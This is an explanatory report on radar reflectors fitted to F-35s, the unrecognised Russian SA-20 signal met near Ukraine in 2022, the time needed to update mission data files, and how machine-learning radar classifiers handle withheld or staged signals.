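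An ideal lens has a maximum radar cross-section of 4π³*a*⁴/λ², where *a* is its radius and λ is the wavelength. For a hypothetical lens 10 centimetres across, the maximum is 0.86 square metres at 10 gigahertz and 0.08 at 3 gigahertz. At 100 megahertz the wavelength is 3 metres, so the lens is far too small to focus the wave and the reflector has little effect.

### Why air forces fit them

Air traffic safety is the most clearly supported reason for fitting radar reflectors to stealth aircraft in peacetime. A spokesman for Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, said in a statement published by C4ISRNET (2019) that the reflectors let air traffic controllers and others track the aircraft at air shows, on ferry flights and in training. Controllers normally also receive signals from a transponder, a device that broadcasts an aircraft's identity and often its position. A reflector has no electronics,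 so it still works if the transponder fails.

The same statement covers most training, which doesn't require stealth. Crews take the reflectors off when an exercise does require it.

The evidence that air forces also want to conceal the true signature is indirect. The Aviationist has argued since 2018 that the reflectors exaggerate the F-35's cross-section so that an opponent cannot collect details of the real signature. Its examples include a show of force against North Korea in August 2017, in which F-35Bs flew with reflectors. But reflectors would also have helped allied controllers follow that flight, so it fits either explanation. Lockheed Martin's statement does not mention concealment.

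The US Air Force guards the signatures of its stealth aircraft at home. Aftergood (2006), in *Inadvertent Tracking of "Sight Sensitive" Objects*, quotes a 2005 instruction from Edwards Air Force Base that forbids personnel to point radars, infrared sensors or personal cameras at stealth aircraft. The only exception is for flight safety, and recording must stop as soon as the safety incident ends. If the Air Force worries about recordings made by its own staff, it has good reason to worry about those made by foreign radars. Concealment is therefore a likely motive for fitting reflectors, although the instruction does not concern them.

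### Flights with and without reflectors

Photographs usually show whether an F-35 is carrying reflectors, so outsiders have a partial record.

| Date | Flight | Reflectors |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | US show of force against North Korea | Yes |
| January 2018 | US F-35As taking off from Kadena, Japan | No |
| September 2018 | US Marine Corps strike in Afghanistan | Yes |
| April 2019 | First US Air Force F-35A strikes, in Iraq | Yes |
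| February 2022 | US patrol over Poland | No |
| November 2022 | Falcon Strike exercise, Italy | Some aircraft |
| Autumn 2025 | Armed US F-35Bs in Puerto Rico | Some aircraft |
| February 2026 | US F-35As flying from Britain towards the Middle East | Yes |

The flight over Poland took place four days after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Aviationist's *U.S. F-35s Have Flown Patrols Over Eastern Europe Without Radar Reflectors* (2022) calls it the first sighting of American or allied F-35s near enemy airspace without reflectors. Because the US Air Force released the photographs itself, the article concludes that NATO wanted the change known.

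Later that year, F-35s from three countries trained at Amendola Air Base in southern Italy. Some American and Dutch aircraft flew without reflectors to make the exercise more realistic, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. And Dutch F-35s Have Flown Without Radar Reflectors* (2022). The Aviationist had never seen an Italian F-35 without them. Allies flying the same aircraft may therefore expose its radar signature to different degrees, and an opponent can learn it by observing the least careful ally.

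Crews sometimes keep the reflectors on in combat. The Marine Corps did so in Afghanistan because the Taliban had no radars. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force’s F-35A Jets With Radar Reflectors And External AIM-9X Missiles* (2019) shows that Air Force jets also kept theirs on in Iraq, while carrying external missiles that made the aircraft less stealthy.

The recent cases suggest that crews decide whether to fit reflectors based on the threat. The Aviationist (2025) noticed that some of the armed F-35Bs in Puerto Rico had no reflectors while President Trump was considering strikes in Venezuela, which had Russian-made air defences. The following February, six F-35As of the Vermont Air National Guard left RAF Lakenheath with reflectors on. In *F-35As Depart for Middle East After Lakenheath Stopover* (2026), The Aviationist expected crews to remove them in the region when required. An opponent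 watching an airfield might treat the removal of reflectors as a warning of an attack, but the exercise in Italy shows that this could be a false alarm.

### What reflectors leave exposed

A reflector does not hide an aircraft's shape, so engineers can build a computer model from photographs and calculate roughly how the aircraft would scatter radar waves, although they would have to guess at the coatings and materials. Actual parts would reduce the guesswork. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *F-35 Canopy And Weapons Bay Door Loss To China*, describe a real possibility that China has an F-35 canopy and weapons bay door.

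Radar reflectors also leave the aircraft's heat unchanged. In August 2026, TechRadar's *China claims its AI missile system can track F-22 and F-35* reported that Chinese researchers had built a model that recognised the two fighters' infrared signatures with more than 90 per cent accuracy. The researchers tested it on simulated targets, so its accuracy against real aircraft is unknown. They may have lacked enough real recordings, or they may have chosen simulation because it is cheaper.

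Opponents can learn more from the aircraft's transmissions and habits. F-35s often appear on public flight-tracking websites because their transponders are on, which lets anyone record their routes and speeds. Receivers can also pick up their radios and radars when crews use them. Over time, an opponent could learn how F-35s meet tankers or patrol a border, but crews may fly differently in war.

Low-frequency radar may let an opponent record almost the same echo as in wartime, even when the aircraft carries reflectors. Stealth shaping works best at the higher frequencies that radars use to guide weapons. When the wavelength approaches the size of a wing or tail fin, the part resonates and scatters the wave much more strongly. The Aviationist considers radars below 300 megahertz, with wavelengths of more than a metre, particularly dangerous to stealth aircraft. Small reflectors add little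 to the echo at those wavelengths, so peacetime and wartime recordings should look similar.

Low-frequency radars locate aircraft too inaccurately to replace the radars that guide missiles. *China studied US stealth aircraft — and learned the wrong lessons* (Peck, 2026) reports on an analysis by Derek Ecklebe, a US Air Force major, who found that Chinese publications overrate low-frequency and passive sensors. Ecklebe says that Chinese assessments of American stealth "often diverge from technical reality and operational practice". He blames an excessive focus on technology over tactics, rather than the reflectors. His evidence includes Chinese media and military journals, and China's secret radar measurements may be more accurate than what it publishes.

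### Has anyone recorded the true signature?

The best-known claim comes from the German radar manufacturer Hensoldt, which says it tracked two F-35s for 150 kilometres as they left the 2018 Berlin Air Show. C4ISRNET reports that Hensoldt's engineers set up a passive radar called TwInvis at a nearby pony farm after the aircraft had stayed on the ground throughout the show.

A passive radar picks up other transmitters' broadcasts, such as FM radio, after they bounce off an aircraft, and transmits nothing itself. It measures how much later the echo arrives than the direct signal. Each delay places the aircraft on an ellipse with the transmitter and receiver at its foci, and the aircraft is where the ellipses from several transmitters cross. Gee gave a bomber's position in a similar way, using crossing hyperbolas.

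The two F-35s had reflectors on, and a source close to the programme told C4ISRNET that this made tracking certain. Hensoldt replied that the reflectors were irrelevant because passive radar uses different frequencies. The company's claim has some basis in physics, because FM waves are about 3 metres long and an ordinary Luneburg lens sends its echo back to the transmitter, not to a receiver elsewhere.

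The transponders are a more serious problem, because Hensoldt's engineers used their signals to match the radar readings to the aircraft and so knew where to look. The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Story Of A German Radar Vendor* (2019) concludes that the episode neither proves nor rules out an ability to track F-35s whose pilots are trying to avoid detection. Even a successful track would show only where an aircraft was, not how strong its echo is from every angle, least of all at the higher frequencies where stealth matters most.

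The evidence about Russia is weaker. The same article says Russian forces in Syria had reportedly characterised the F-22's signature at certain wavelengths, but it gives no measurements. It adds that they might do the same with Israeli F-35s.

Iran has had better opportunities to record the F-35's true radar signature. F-35s were the first aircraft into Iran and the last out during the American strikes of June 2025, according to The Aviationist's *F-35s Paved the Way for Strike Package During Operation Midnight Hammer* (2025). Their crews had presumably removed the reflectors, so any Iranian radar that detected the aircraft could have recorded part of that signature.

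In March 2026, an F-35A made an emergency landing after being hit over Iran. Iran's state broadcaster, PressTV, reports in *Pentagon finally admits Iran struck US F-35 fighter jet* (2026) that the Pentagon's inspector general has confirmed that Iranian fire caused the damage. 19FortyFive, a defence website, notes that the Iranian video appears to come from an infrared camera. The defenders may have tracked the aircraft by its heat, in which case the hit is weak evidence about its radar signature.

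None of these claims comes with a published measurement of an F-35's echo without reflectors, though a country that had such a measurement would probably keep it secret.

### A disguise that the observer can see

A deception is unlikely to create a false belief in an observer who knows about it. The German analysts who heard about Jay in 1941 would have formed a false belief if they had accepted the story. A radar analyst who sees four reflectors in a photograph of an F-35 has no reason to believe that the strong echo is the aircraft's wartime signature. The analyst can discard the recording or accurately label it "F-35 with reflectors".

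Correcting the recording is much harder. The reflector's echo and the aircraft's own echo reach the radar as combined waves, which can reinforce or partly cancel each other. If the reflector has a radar cross-section of 10 square metres and the aircraft has one of 0.001, the aircraft's echo raises or lowers the total by at most about 2 per cent. If the reflector's echo is only 300 times stronger than the aircraft's, the change is still no more than about 12 per cent. A radar with a calibration error of one decibel, or about 26 per cent, could not measure either change reliably.

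A radar with very fine resolution might separate the reflectors from the nose and tail, because they are at different places on the aircraft. Even then, the reflectors' strong echoes could hide the weaker ones. An observer who knows about the reflectors knows that the data are unrepresentative but still lacks the true signature. In practice, a known reflector has nearly the same effect as withholding a radar mode, since in both cases the observer knows that information is missing.

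Reflectors could still create a false entry through carelessness. If software labelled each track from the aircraft's transponder and nobody recorded whether the aircraft carried reflectors, the strong echo would enter the library as "F-35", and a classifier trained on that library could learn to associate the F-35 with that echo.

To mislead a careful observer, an air force would have to alter the radar signature of an aircraft that appeared to carry no reflectors. For example, it could hide another reflector behind a panel that lets radar waves through and leave it there when crews removed the four visible ones. Official photographs showing no reflectors on the aircraft would then make the false signature more convincing. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this.

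## F-35s meet an unrecognised Russian radar in 2022

Radar reflectors limit what foreign militaries can learn about an F-35 from radar, but the aircraft also collects signals. In early 2022, American F-35s flying near Ukraine picked up a radar signal that matched nothing in their threat library, even though intelligence officers already knew which missile system was at that location. The unit's commander thought the system might have been using a wartime reserve mode. Almost everything public about the episode comes from one interview with him.

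### What Colonel Andrle said

Twelve F-35s and about 300 airmen from Hill Air Force Base in Utah arrived in Germany on 16 February 2022, eight days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They stayed until early May. Defense News reports that their mission was to gather as much electronic data as possible on the missile systems and aircraft in the region. Without crossing the border or firing any weapons, the jets observed air defences in Ukraine and in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and passed the positions of missile sites to allied forces.

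On 20 March 2023, Colonel Craig Andrle, who commanded the 388th Fighter Wing, said that his jet had not identified an SA-20 air-defence system as one, although intelligence had located it and he had no doubt that it was there. He said that the SA-20 was "operating, potentially, in a war reserve mode that we haven't seen before". He did not give the date or place of the encounter, or any measurements of the signal. SA-20 is NATO's name for two versions of the Russian S-300, the PMU-1 and PMU-2, according to *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* (Trevithick, 2026).

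Later accounts often drop the word "potentially". *Airborne Electromagnetic Warfare in NATO* (Bronk, 2025), published by the British think tank RUSI, quotes Andrle's qualification but also states as fact that Russian systems were using "war modes" that NATO had not observed before. Bronk's RUSI commentary, *Airborne Electromagnetic Warfare is Critical for NATO’s Airpower Edge*, omits the qualification. Bronk interviewed specialists in several air forces and could not cite much of what they told him, so he may know more than he can print. But the only source he cites for this episode is Andrle's interview, so his version does not count as independent confirmation.

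### Why the signal may not have matched

An unfamiliar transmission can come from a new threat or from a known radar in a different mode, as Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026) points out. Even if intelligence was right about the SA-20, there are at least five possible explanations for why the F-35s didn't recognise it.

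| Explanation | What would have happened | Deliberate secrecy? |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve mode | The crew used a mode that Russia had kept off the air | Yes |
| New software | Russian engineers had recently changed the signal | Not necessarily |
| Rare ordinary mode | Collectors had never been in range when a crew used it | No |
| Incomplete mission data file | Other NATO databases held the signal, but the F-35's file did not | No |
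| Poor reception | The jet measured too little of a known signal to match it | No |

The timing favours a reserve mode, since its owner would be most likely to release it at the start of a war. But those same weeks would have given Russian engineers a reason to write new software. Bronk reports that most of the notable ground and naval radars in Russian and Chinese service can take a new signal pattern through a simple USB connection, and that their owners regularly reprogram them. If engineers had written the signal in January 2022, Russia would have had almost no peacetime use of it to hide, but it would have been missing from the F-35's library just as if Russia had kept it secret for ten years.

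It is also unclear whom Andrle meant by "we". If he meant all of NATO, which is how Bronk reads him, nobody in the alliance had recorded the signal. If he meant only his own pilots, a recording might have been in another country's database or in a queue at an American laboratory.

The F-35s may have received the signal poorly because they stayed on NATO's side of the border, where the radar's main beam may not have pointed at them. They might then have picked up only the weaker energy that leaks out to the sides. Vedula and colleagues note that modern beam-shaping makes this leakage increasingly difficult to detect. Andrle presumably knew how good the reception was and still suggested a reserve mode, which counts somewhat against poor reception as the explanation. Without the recordings, the reserve mode is plausible but not established.

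### A failure to identify, not to detect

Some news outlets reported the mismatch as a more serious failure. Defence Security Asia's *F-35 Inability to Detect Russian S-300 Frequencies “Alarming”* claims that the aircraft could not detect all the Russian air defences in Ukraine, and a second article from the same outlet repeats the claim. The original report may have encouraged the mistake by attributing the mismatch to air defences' digital ways of evading notice.

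Detecting a radar means noticing its signal, while identifying it means working out which type of radar sent the signal. Andrle described a failure to identify. The jet must have detected the object, since it flagged it. The headline of EurAsian Times' *Unusual Failure! F-35 Jets Operating In ‘Stealth Mode’ & Helping Ukraine ‘Failed’* is alarming, but the article's first sentence correctly says that the F-35s detected S-300 emissions that did not match their database.

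An F-35 recognises other radars with passive receivers, which would have picked up no unfamiliar signal from a silent S-300. An account in Al-Musallh Magazine wrongly claims that Andrle searched for the S-300 with his own radar and got no echo because the S-300 had stopped transmitting and was only listening. A radar signal reflects off the target's metal whether or not the target is transmitting.

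### How a known location supplied the name

After the jet flagged the object, Air Force personnel updated the data and loaded it into the aircraft. Defense News says that NATO aircraft could then identify the object and locate it. Bronk's account differs slightly in that he says the F-35 could already locate the source of the signal, and that analysts used this location to match the signal to a known SA-20 site.

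An aircraft's receiver can locate a radar without transmitting by measuring the signal's direction from several points along the flight path. Lines drawn in those directions cross at the radar. A one-degree error could make a line miss a radar 200 kilometres away by about 3.5 kilometres (200 × tan 1°). Analysts can then check satellite photographs and other intelligence for radars inside the area of uncertainty. If the only radar there belongs to an SA-20, they can identify the source of the signal even though the signal matches nothing in the library.

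The method is weaker where several radars stand close together, because analysts cannot tell from location alone which of them sent the signal. It can also fail if the intelligence is old, as Israel found with Syria's mobile SA-6s in 1973. Analysts can gain confidence by waiting for the battery to move. If the signal moves with it, the signal probably came from the battery's equipment, although a decoy transmitter travelling with the battery would produce the same result.

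A complete library of friendly signals also helps. Bronk explains that an air force that knows every signal its own side transmits can, in theory, presume that any unknown signal is hostile. With that presumption, the F-35 pilots would still not have known that they were looking at an SA-20, but they would have had a reason to be careful.

Because the battery's position and type were already known, the mismatch put nobody in direct danger. In a war with Russia, an unfamiliar signal might be the first sign of a battery. Pilots would not know which missile they faced or how far away to stay. Their jammers might also work badly. A fighter's jammer usually has much less power than a large ground radar, so it cannot rely on overwhelming the radar with noise and needs a signal designed for that threat. The mission data file also supplies that signal design.

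### How long a gap can last

Neither Andrle nor Defense News said how long the update took. Vedula and colleagues provide the best public guide to the usual time, based on estimates from the specialists responsible for each step.

| Step | Best | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse one signal | 1 hour | 1–4 days | 3 months |
| Share and archive the result | Minutes | 4 hours | 3 days |
| Describe the emitter | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
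| Update the mission data file | Within 1 week | 6 months | The intelligence is never found |
| Test an update for the F-16 | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Test an update for the F-35 | No separate estimate | 6 months | 12 months |
| Load the update | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or not at all |

In the best case, an emergency update for a single enemy radar takes priority over other work. The average case reflects people's typical experience, and the worst case usually combines low priority with several delays, such as a broken computer and an absent specialist. All three are people's estimates, since the RAND team did not time the work.

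The long testing times apply mainly to changes in an aircraft's flight software, which must pass security and safety checks. Testing a new mission data file takes hours, according to Vedula and colleagues, so it would be wrong to add six months of F-35 testing to the estimated time for every library update.

Without those months, the average times for each step still add up to about seven months from recording a signal to loading the new file, and the best times add up to roughly two weeks. Real updates may be faster where steps overlap, and an urgent one can skip some early work if the intelligence already exists.

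The F-35s from Hill were in Europe for less than three months, so at the average pace a correction would have arrived long after they had gone home. Defense News describes the update as part of what the deployment achieved, which suggests that it came faster than average. Knowing the radar's location would have helped, because analysts did not have to spend weeks identifying the source of the signal.

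### Faster updates since 2021

Vedula and colleagues finished their research in September 2021, just after the Air Force created the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, partly to speed up reprogramming. The wing's commander, Colonel Larry Fenner, later said in *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) that updates had historically come out once or twice a year.

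Commanders have since aimed to deliver updates within three hours. Losey (2024), in *US Air Force says it’s on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates*, reports that Fenner's predecessor had called a three-hour update a "moonshot" but now considered it within reach. Fenner told DefenseScoop (2024) that he wanted to send out fixes less than three hours after somebody discovered a problem. Because the three hours would start only at discovery, the wing could meet its target even if a signal had sat unnoticed in a recording for weeks.

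Figures for the wing's achievements are less precise. A US Navy press release from October 2024 said that the squadron that prepares F-35 mission data files had helped halve production time for the Marine Corps. Fenner declined to tell Air & Space Forces Magazine how long a cycle then took, so outsiders can't tell how many days or months were saved. *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (Breaking Defense, September 2025) reported that the wing had also halved the time for reprogramming waveforms in some cases. Much of that work concerns the signals that American aircraft transmit to disrupt enemy equipment, rather than teaching a receiver to recognise a radar.

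Breaking Defense reported in February 2026 that the wing could complete the whole process in hours for a growing number of systems, but that older aircraft could still take months. RAND's best case was about two weeks. One type of aircraft could therefore recognise an opponent's new radar mode on the first day of a war, while another might not recognise it for the rest of the campaign.

Speeding up one step may barely shorten the whole process. According to Bronk, Britain's Royal Air Force found that fairly simple AI tools let it analyse large datasets from one of its aircraft more than 21,000 per cent faster, or about 211 times as fast. Applied to RAND's average figures, that would cut four days of analysis to about 27 minutes, but the seven-month total would shrink by only four days. Bronk therefore argues that the centres that write mission data files need investment too. Vedula and colleagues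 similarly argue that automating a single step of the American process would mostly lengthen the queue at the next one.

Newer methods are meant to avoid some of the queues. In a 2021 test, the US Air Force sent a library update to an F-16 in flight. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that it had flown an F-35 with a machine-learning model that identified emitters and displayed the results to the pilot. After the flight, engineers labelled new emitters with an automated tool, retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the next flight. Lockheed Martin paid for the project, called Overwatch, without an Air Force contract.

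Trevithick notes that the total time is unknown because the company did not say how long engineers took to obtain the data and send the new model back to the jet. The test took place in Nevada, where the engineers could presumably find out what each emitter was. Near Ukraine, intelligence on the SA-20's location made that identification possible. Without it, retraining a model in minutes would not help until somebody had worked out how to label the new signal.

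### Combat aircraft as collectors

The 2022 recording came from F-35s rather than from one of the few specialised collection aircraft. Bronk says that the F-35 and most other modern fighters, including the Typhoon, Rafale and Gripen, can automatically record radar signals during ordinary missions. More than 1,300 F-35s are in service worldwide, according to Lockheed Martin, while the United States has about 20 Rivet Joints and Combat Sents. Most of those fighters are far from any Russian radar on a given day, and they do not carry specialist crews, but they still add many receivers.

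The more receivers there are, the harder it is for a radar crew to practise in secret by waiting until none is in range. If each receiver is in range 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a crew facing one receiver can practise unheard 95 per cent of the time. With 20 receivers, that falls to 36 per cent (0.95^20), and with 50 to about 8 per cent. The crew may also fail to notice an F-35 flying without reflectors.

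Fighters may also record more realistic radar behaviour. Bronk suggests that enemy operators are more careful about what they transmit near a known intelligence aircraft than when monitoring fighters that might attack. Israel gained the same advantage by sending drones to provoke Syrian radars, although the F-35s did not have to imitate another aircraft.

However, somebody has to find the useful signal among the terabytes of recordings gathered every day. According to RUSI's commentary, air forces still do not capture most of the data from such sensors and feed it into the analysis that produces mission data. In late 2024, Fenner said that F-35 recordings went to American centres after the aircraft landed. He was still looking for a tool that could automatically pick out unusual signals there. The SA-20 was an easy case because the pilots knew that something should have matched and had not,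 so nobody had to discover the anomaly in an archive months later.

### What Russia gained and gave away

If the SA-20 crew did use a reserve mode, Russia gained almost nothing from it against the F-35s, which were not attacking and whose pilots already knew where the battery was. Any benefit must have come from the war with Ukraine. An unfamiliar signal might have left Ukrainian pilots without a proper warning or made Ukrainian jamming less effective. The mode might also have been better than the ordinary ones, for example at tracking low aircraft or resisting interference, and such an advantage can last after everybody has recorded the signal. Nobody has published evidence for measuring these gains.

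If Russia had first used the mode in a war with NATO, the alliance would have needed between two weeks and seven months to correct its files at the speeds RAND described, and its pilots would have been at risk throughout. Instead, NATO could correct them while nobody was shooting at its aircraft. Even if the F-35s recorded the signal at the end of their deployment, in early May 2022, an update at the average pace would have been ready by about December. Bronk considers it reasonable to assume that the signal went into allied libraries and then into the files of many other NATO aircraft. He adds that engineers could have designed jamming against it.

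Russia could hardly have used the mode against Ukraine without exposing it to NATO. British RC-135s flew over the Black Sea during the war, including on missions that American crews lacked political permission to fly, and Bronk thinks they probably recorded Russian missile radars in reserve modes. In 2023, a senior American soldier said his corps was also supplying Ukrainian teams with more than 30 satellite snapshots of the radio spectrum a day. Russian commanders therefore had to choose between the mode's value in the current war and its value in a possible later one. Solomon's advice to use such capabilities only when absolutely necessary does not settle that choice for a country already at war. It is also possible that nobody chose deliberately and a local crew switched to the mode because it worked.

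US F-35s also exposed something, because they patrolled over Poland that February without radar reflectors. Colonel Brad Bashore, another officer in Andrle's wing, said of the opposing forces, "They're doing the same thing that we're doing."

How useful NATO's recording is now depends on whether Russian crews still use the signal. According to RUSI's commentary, the war has since made Russia many times faster at changing its radar and electronic warfare signals. Russia may have replaced the 2022 mode, or may have had others that it never used near the F-35s. In either case, an entry based on the recording could describe the 2022 signal accurately but be a poor guide to what an SA-20 would transmit next. The recording might still be useful because it shows one more thing the radar's hardware can do, and new software cannot make that hardware transmit at frequencies beyond its physical limits.

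## What a trained classifier does with missing and false signals

When F-35s picked up an unfamiliar radar signal near Ukraine in 2022, they flagged it as unidentified. A machine-learning classifier might have mislabeled it with near-total confidence, because many classifiers have no option to label a signal as unknown. How badly a classifier fails depends on what the opponent hid or staged in peacetime, and on the classifier's design, which engineers can change.

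### A withheld mode and a forced choice

Two new hypothetical radars, A and B, are equally common. Radar A's pulse repetition intervals follow a bell curve centred on 1,000 microseconds, and Radar B's follow one centred on 1,400. Both curves have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 microseconds. Using the interval alone is a reasonable simplification. *Towards Radar Emitter Recognition in Changing Environments with Domain Generalization* (2023) calls the interval the principal parameter for recognising radars, usually supported by other measurements. When war starts, A switches to 1,300 microseconds.

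A conventional library might accept any value within three standard deviations of a radar's average. Radar A's window then runs from 940 to 1,060 microseconds and radar B's from 1,340 to 1,460. The new signal falls in neither window, so the receiver reports it as unknown.

A closed-set classifier must assign every signal to one of the classes in its training data. A Bayesian version does this by comparing how likely each radar is to produce the measurement. The height of a bell curve at *z* standard deviations from its centre is proportional to e^(−*z*²/2). The signal at 1,300 is 15 standard deviations from A's centre and five from B's, so the odds in favour of B are e^((15² − 5²)/2) = e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43, to 1.

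The answer is wrong, and the data don't justify the classifier's confidence. B would produce a measurement this far from its centre only about once in 1.7 million measurements. The classifier doesn't take this into account because it only compares the radars with each other. B fits the signal very badly, but A fits far worse, so the classifier strongly favours B. The library's test is cruder, but it checks each radar separately, so it can reject both.

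The size of the margin also depends on the shape of the curve far from any recording. A Cauchy curve has a similar hump but much thicker tails, with a height proportional to 1/(1 + *z*²). If engineers used Cauchy curves with a width of 20 microseconds, the classifier would favour B for the same signal by only about 8.7 to 1 (226 to 26). Engineers could not tell from peacetime recordings which curve was right at 1,300 microseconds, because none of the recordings lies there.

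This matters when other evidence is available. Suppose intelligence about the location makes A 1,000 times as likely as B before anyone measures the signal. That would easily outweigh odds of 8.7 to 1 in favor of B, but it would make no practical difference to odds of e^100 to 1. An overconfident classifier can therefore outweigh the kind of evidence that let analysts name the SA-20.

Many neural networks have the same weakness, although they do not usually fit bell curves. They convert their scores into probabilities that add up to 100 per cent across the known classes, so they assign no probability to a radar or mode outside those classes.

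### A few recordings of the hidden mode

Now suppose that 1 per cent of A's training signals came from the 1,300 mode, perhaps because a drone had provoked the crew into using it. If the classifier can represent A as two clusters, the wartime signal lies at the centre of the smaller one. The odds in favour of A become 0.01 × e^12.5, or about 2,700 to 1, where 0.01 reflects how rare the mode was in training and e^12.5 reflects how badly B fits.

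The same recordings would barely help the pilot if the classifier were less flexible, even though collectors had found the secret mode and analysts had labelled it correctly. If the classifier fitted a single bell curve to all of A's signals, the centre would move to 1,003 microseconds and the standard deviation would grow to about 36. The signal at 1,300 would still be more than eight standard deviations from the centre, and the classifier would choose B with odds of about 4.6 billion to 1.

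With two clusters, about four recordings in every million would make the odds even, because the classifier has almost no other evidence at 1,300. A real neural network might ignore such a small group, but the arithmetic shows why one careless transmission can do so much harm to the owner of a reserve mode.

However, the result would be the same if A's owner had staged those recordings and never meant to use an interval of 1,300 in war. The classifier would then identify a decoy transmitting at that interval as A, with odds of 2,700 to 1. A few false recordings do the most harm where there is a gap in the data, which is also where a few true ones help most.

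### When one radar imitates another

False signals have less effect where the classifier already has many genuine ones. Suppose that 20 per cent of A's peacetime signals imitate B at 1,400 microseconds, and that analysts correctly attribute them to A because they know where A is. At 1,400 microseconds, B's curve is at full height and A's false cluster is one-fifth as high, so the probability that a signal there came from A is 0.2/1.2, or about 17 per cent.

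A display that shows only the likeliest radar would still show B, even though A's owner had devoted a fifth of its peacetime transmissions to the deception. As long as the two radars are equally common, the probability of A cannot exceed 50 per cent, even if A imitates B all the time.

The deception could still work if pilots act on probabilities. If A guides missiles and a pilot avoids anything with more than a 10 per cent chance of being A, the pilot will now avoid every B. The mix of signals in the training data also affects the result. If the data contained five times as many signals from A as from B, and the classifier assumed A was really that much more common, it would rate the two equally likely at 1,400. An opponent could shift the mix toward A by transmitting from it more often when collectors are near.

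The 17 per cent is wrong only if A changes its behaviour in war. If A still imitates B a fifth of the time, the classifier has learned something true and useful.

Imitation can also partly expose a secret mode. A's false cluster and B's genuine one are equally far from a signal at 1,300, so the odds in favour of B fall from e^100:1 to 5:1. An armed force that hides one mode and stages another therefore has to keep the two well apart, or the staged signals will make the classifier less confident in its wrong answer.

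Real classifiers use more than one measurement. Frequency, pulse length and direction might rule out B immediately, although a reserve mode could change several of them together. A receiver also misses pulses. If it catches only every second pulse from A, it measures an interval of 2,000 microseconds instead of 1,000. In an area with many radars, it first has to work out which pulses came from the same one.

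### Damaged signals and unfamiliar ones

A classifier that is accurate on damaged signals may still fail on new ones. *Radar working mode recognition based on self-attention multi-kernel dilated convolution network* (2026) describes a network that recognises the air-to-air modes of a simulated fighter radar. Its accuracy was 99.14 per cent under ideal conditions and 88.23 per cent with half the pulses missing and a 50 per cent rate of false ones. The network had learned all the modes in these tests, so the correct answer was always among its options, which would not be true of a withheld mode. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Class Information-Guided Reconstruction for Automatic Modulation Open-Set Recognition*, warn that classifiers trained on a closed set can assign unknown signal types to known classes, with serious consequences for threat assessment.

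*Specific Emitter Identification Handling Modulation Variation with Margin Disparity Discrepancy* (Zhang, Zhou and Li, 2024) comes closer to testing a withheld mode, using ordinary radio transmitters. The researchers recorded seven software-defined radios of the same model. Each radio sent signals with 11 types of modulation, which are ways of varying a wave to carry information. The researchers sorted these types into five groups. A neural network had to identify which radio had sent each signal.

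The network learned to tell the radios apart only within a familiar type of signal. When the training and test signals came from the same group, it was right 94 to 99 per cent of the time. When it was trained on one group and tested on another, its average accuracy fell to 32 per cent, and a second network's was 29 per cent. Guessing would have been right 14 per cent of the time. In one of the worst pairings, the first network scored 17 per cent and attributed nearly every signal to the same radio.

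The experiment used radios instead of radars, and the network had to identify individual devices instead of types. But the signal changed while the hardware stayed the same, as happens when a radar crew switches to a reserve mode. The network already had thousands of labelled training signals, so more recordings of the familiar modulations would probably not have helped much.

### Allowing the answer "unknown"

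Open-set recognition lets a classifier label a signal "unknown". In the two-radar example, engineers could make the classifier reject any signal more than three standard deviations from both centres. It would then treat the signal at 1,300 as the library did.

Researchers have worked on versions for radar for several years. Charlish and Apfeld (2021) compared six ways of recognising unknown emitters for electronic intelligence. They modelled a radar's transmissions as a language, in which small units combine into larger ones. Such a model can estimate how probable a sequence is, and a very improbable sequence may come from an emitter absent from its training data. Xu, Hu and colleagues applied open-set methods to the harder job of telling individual radars apart (*Semi-Global Attention and Inter-Class Multi-constraint Enforced Open-Set Radar Emitter Individual Identification*, 2026).

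Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *ELC*, built a classifier that compares each pulse with typical examples of every known class. If the pulse resembles none of them, there is little evidence for any class, so the uncertainty score rises. The classifier declines to answer when the score exceeds a limit the user sets. On simulated radar pulses with noise 100 times stronger than the signal, declining the uncertain cases improved recall (here, the share of accepted answers that were correct) by up to 46 per cent.

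That measure excludes the signals the classifier declined to label, so a classifier that declines most signals can still score well. The test also relied on noise to make classification difficult. A withheld mode could arrive as a strong, clean signal, and the difficulty would then be that the classifier had no training examples of it. Rabie and colleagues distinguish uncertainty caused by noise from uncertainty caused by lack of knowledge, and they designed their method to measure the latter. But success with noisy versions of known pulses does not show how often the method would catch a clean pulse of a new kind.

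An "unknown" option also produces false alarms. With a window of three standard deviations, a measurement of a genuine signal falls outside about 0.27 per cent of the time. If a receiver takes 200 independent measurements and requires all of them to fit, it will reject about 42 per cent of genuine signals (1 − 0.9973^200). Engineers must therefore widen the windows or tolerate some mismatches, which makes it easier for an opponent's unfamiliar signals to be accepted as known ones.

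The opponent can also choose a secret mode inside another radar's window. If A moved to 1,350 microseconds instead of 1,300, both the library and the open-set classifier would identify it as B. The "unknown" option still limits the opponent, because the safest secret modes are now those that resemble a familiar radar, and these may not suit the radar's task. For example, an interval long enough to be mistaken for a search radar's may be a poor choice for guiding a missile.

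Software can also group pulses by their source without identifying the source. Agnihotri and Kaur (2026), in *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings*, trained a network to place pulses from the same transmitter close together in an abstract space. A second program then grouped the pulses into clusters without being given the number of clusters in advance. In simulated recordings with up to 110 transmitters, about nine of which were active in each short stretch, the best version scored 0.58 on a scale where 1 means perfect grouping. On simpler simulated streams, it scored 0.80 with 10 per cent of the pulses missing and 0.75 with 30 per cent missing.

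The test pulses came from later parts of the same simulated files as the training pulses, so the result mainly shows how hard it is to separate the signals in a crowded band. Grouping would still be a useful first step when a mode has been withheld. It could give an analyst a clean set of pulses 1,300 microseconds apart, which the analyst could then trace to A using location or other intelligence.

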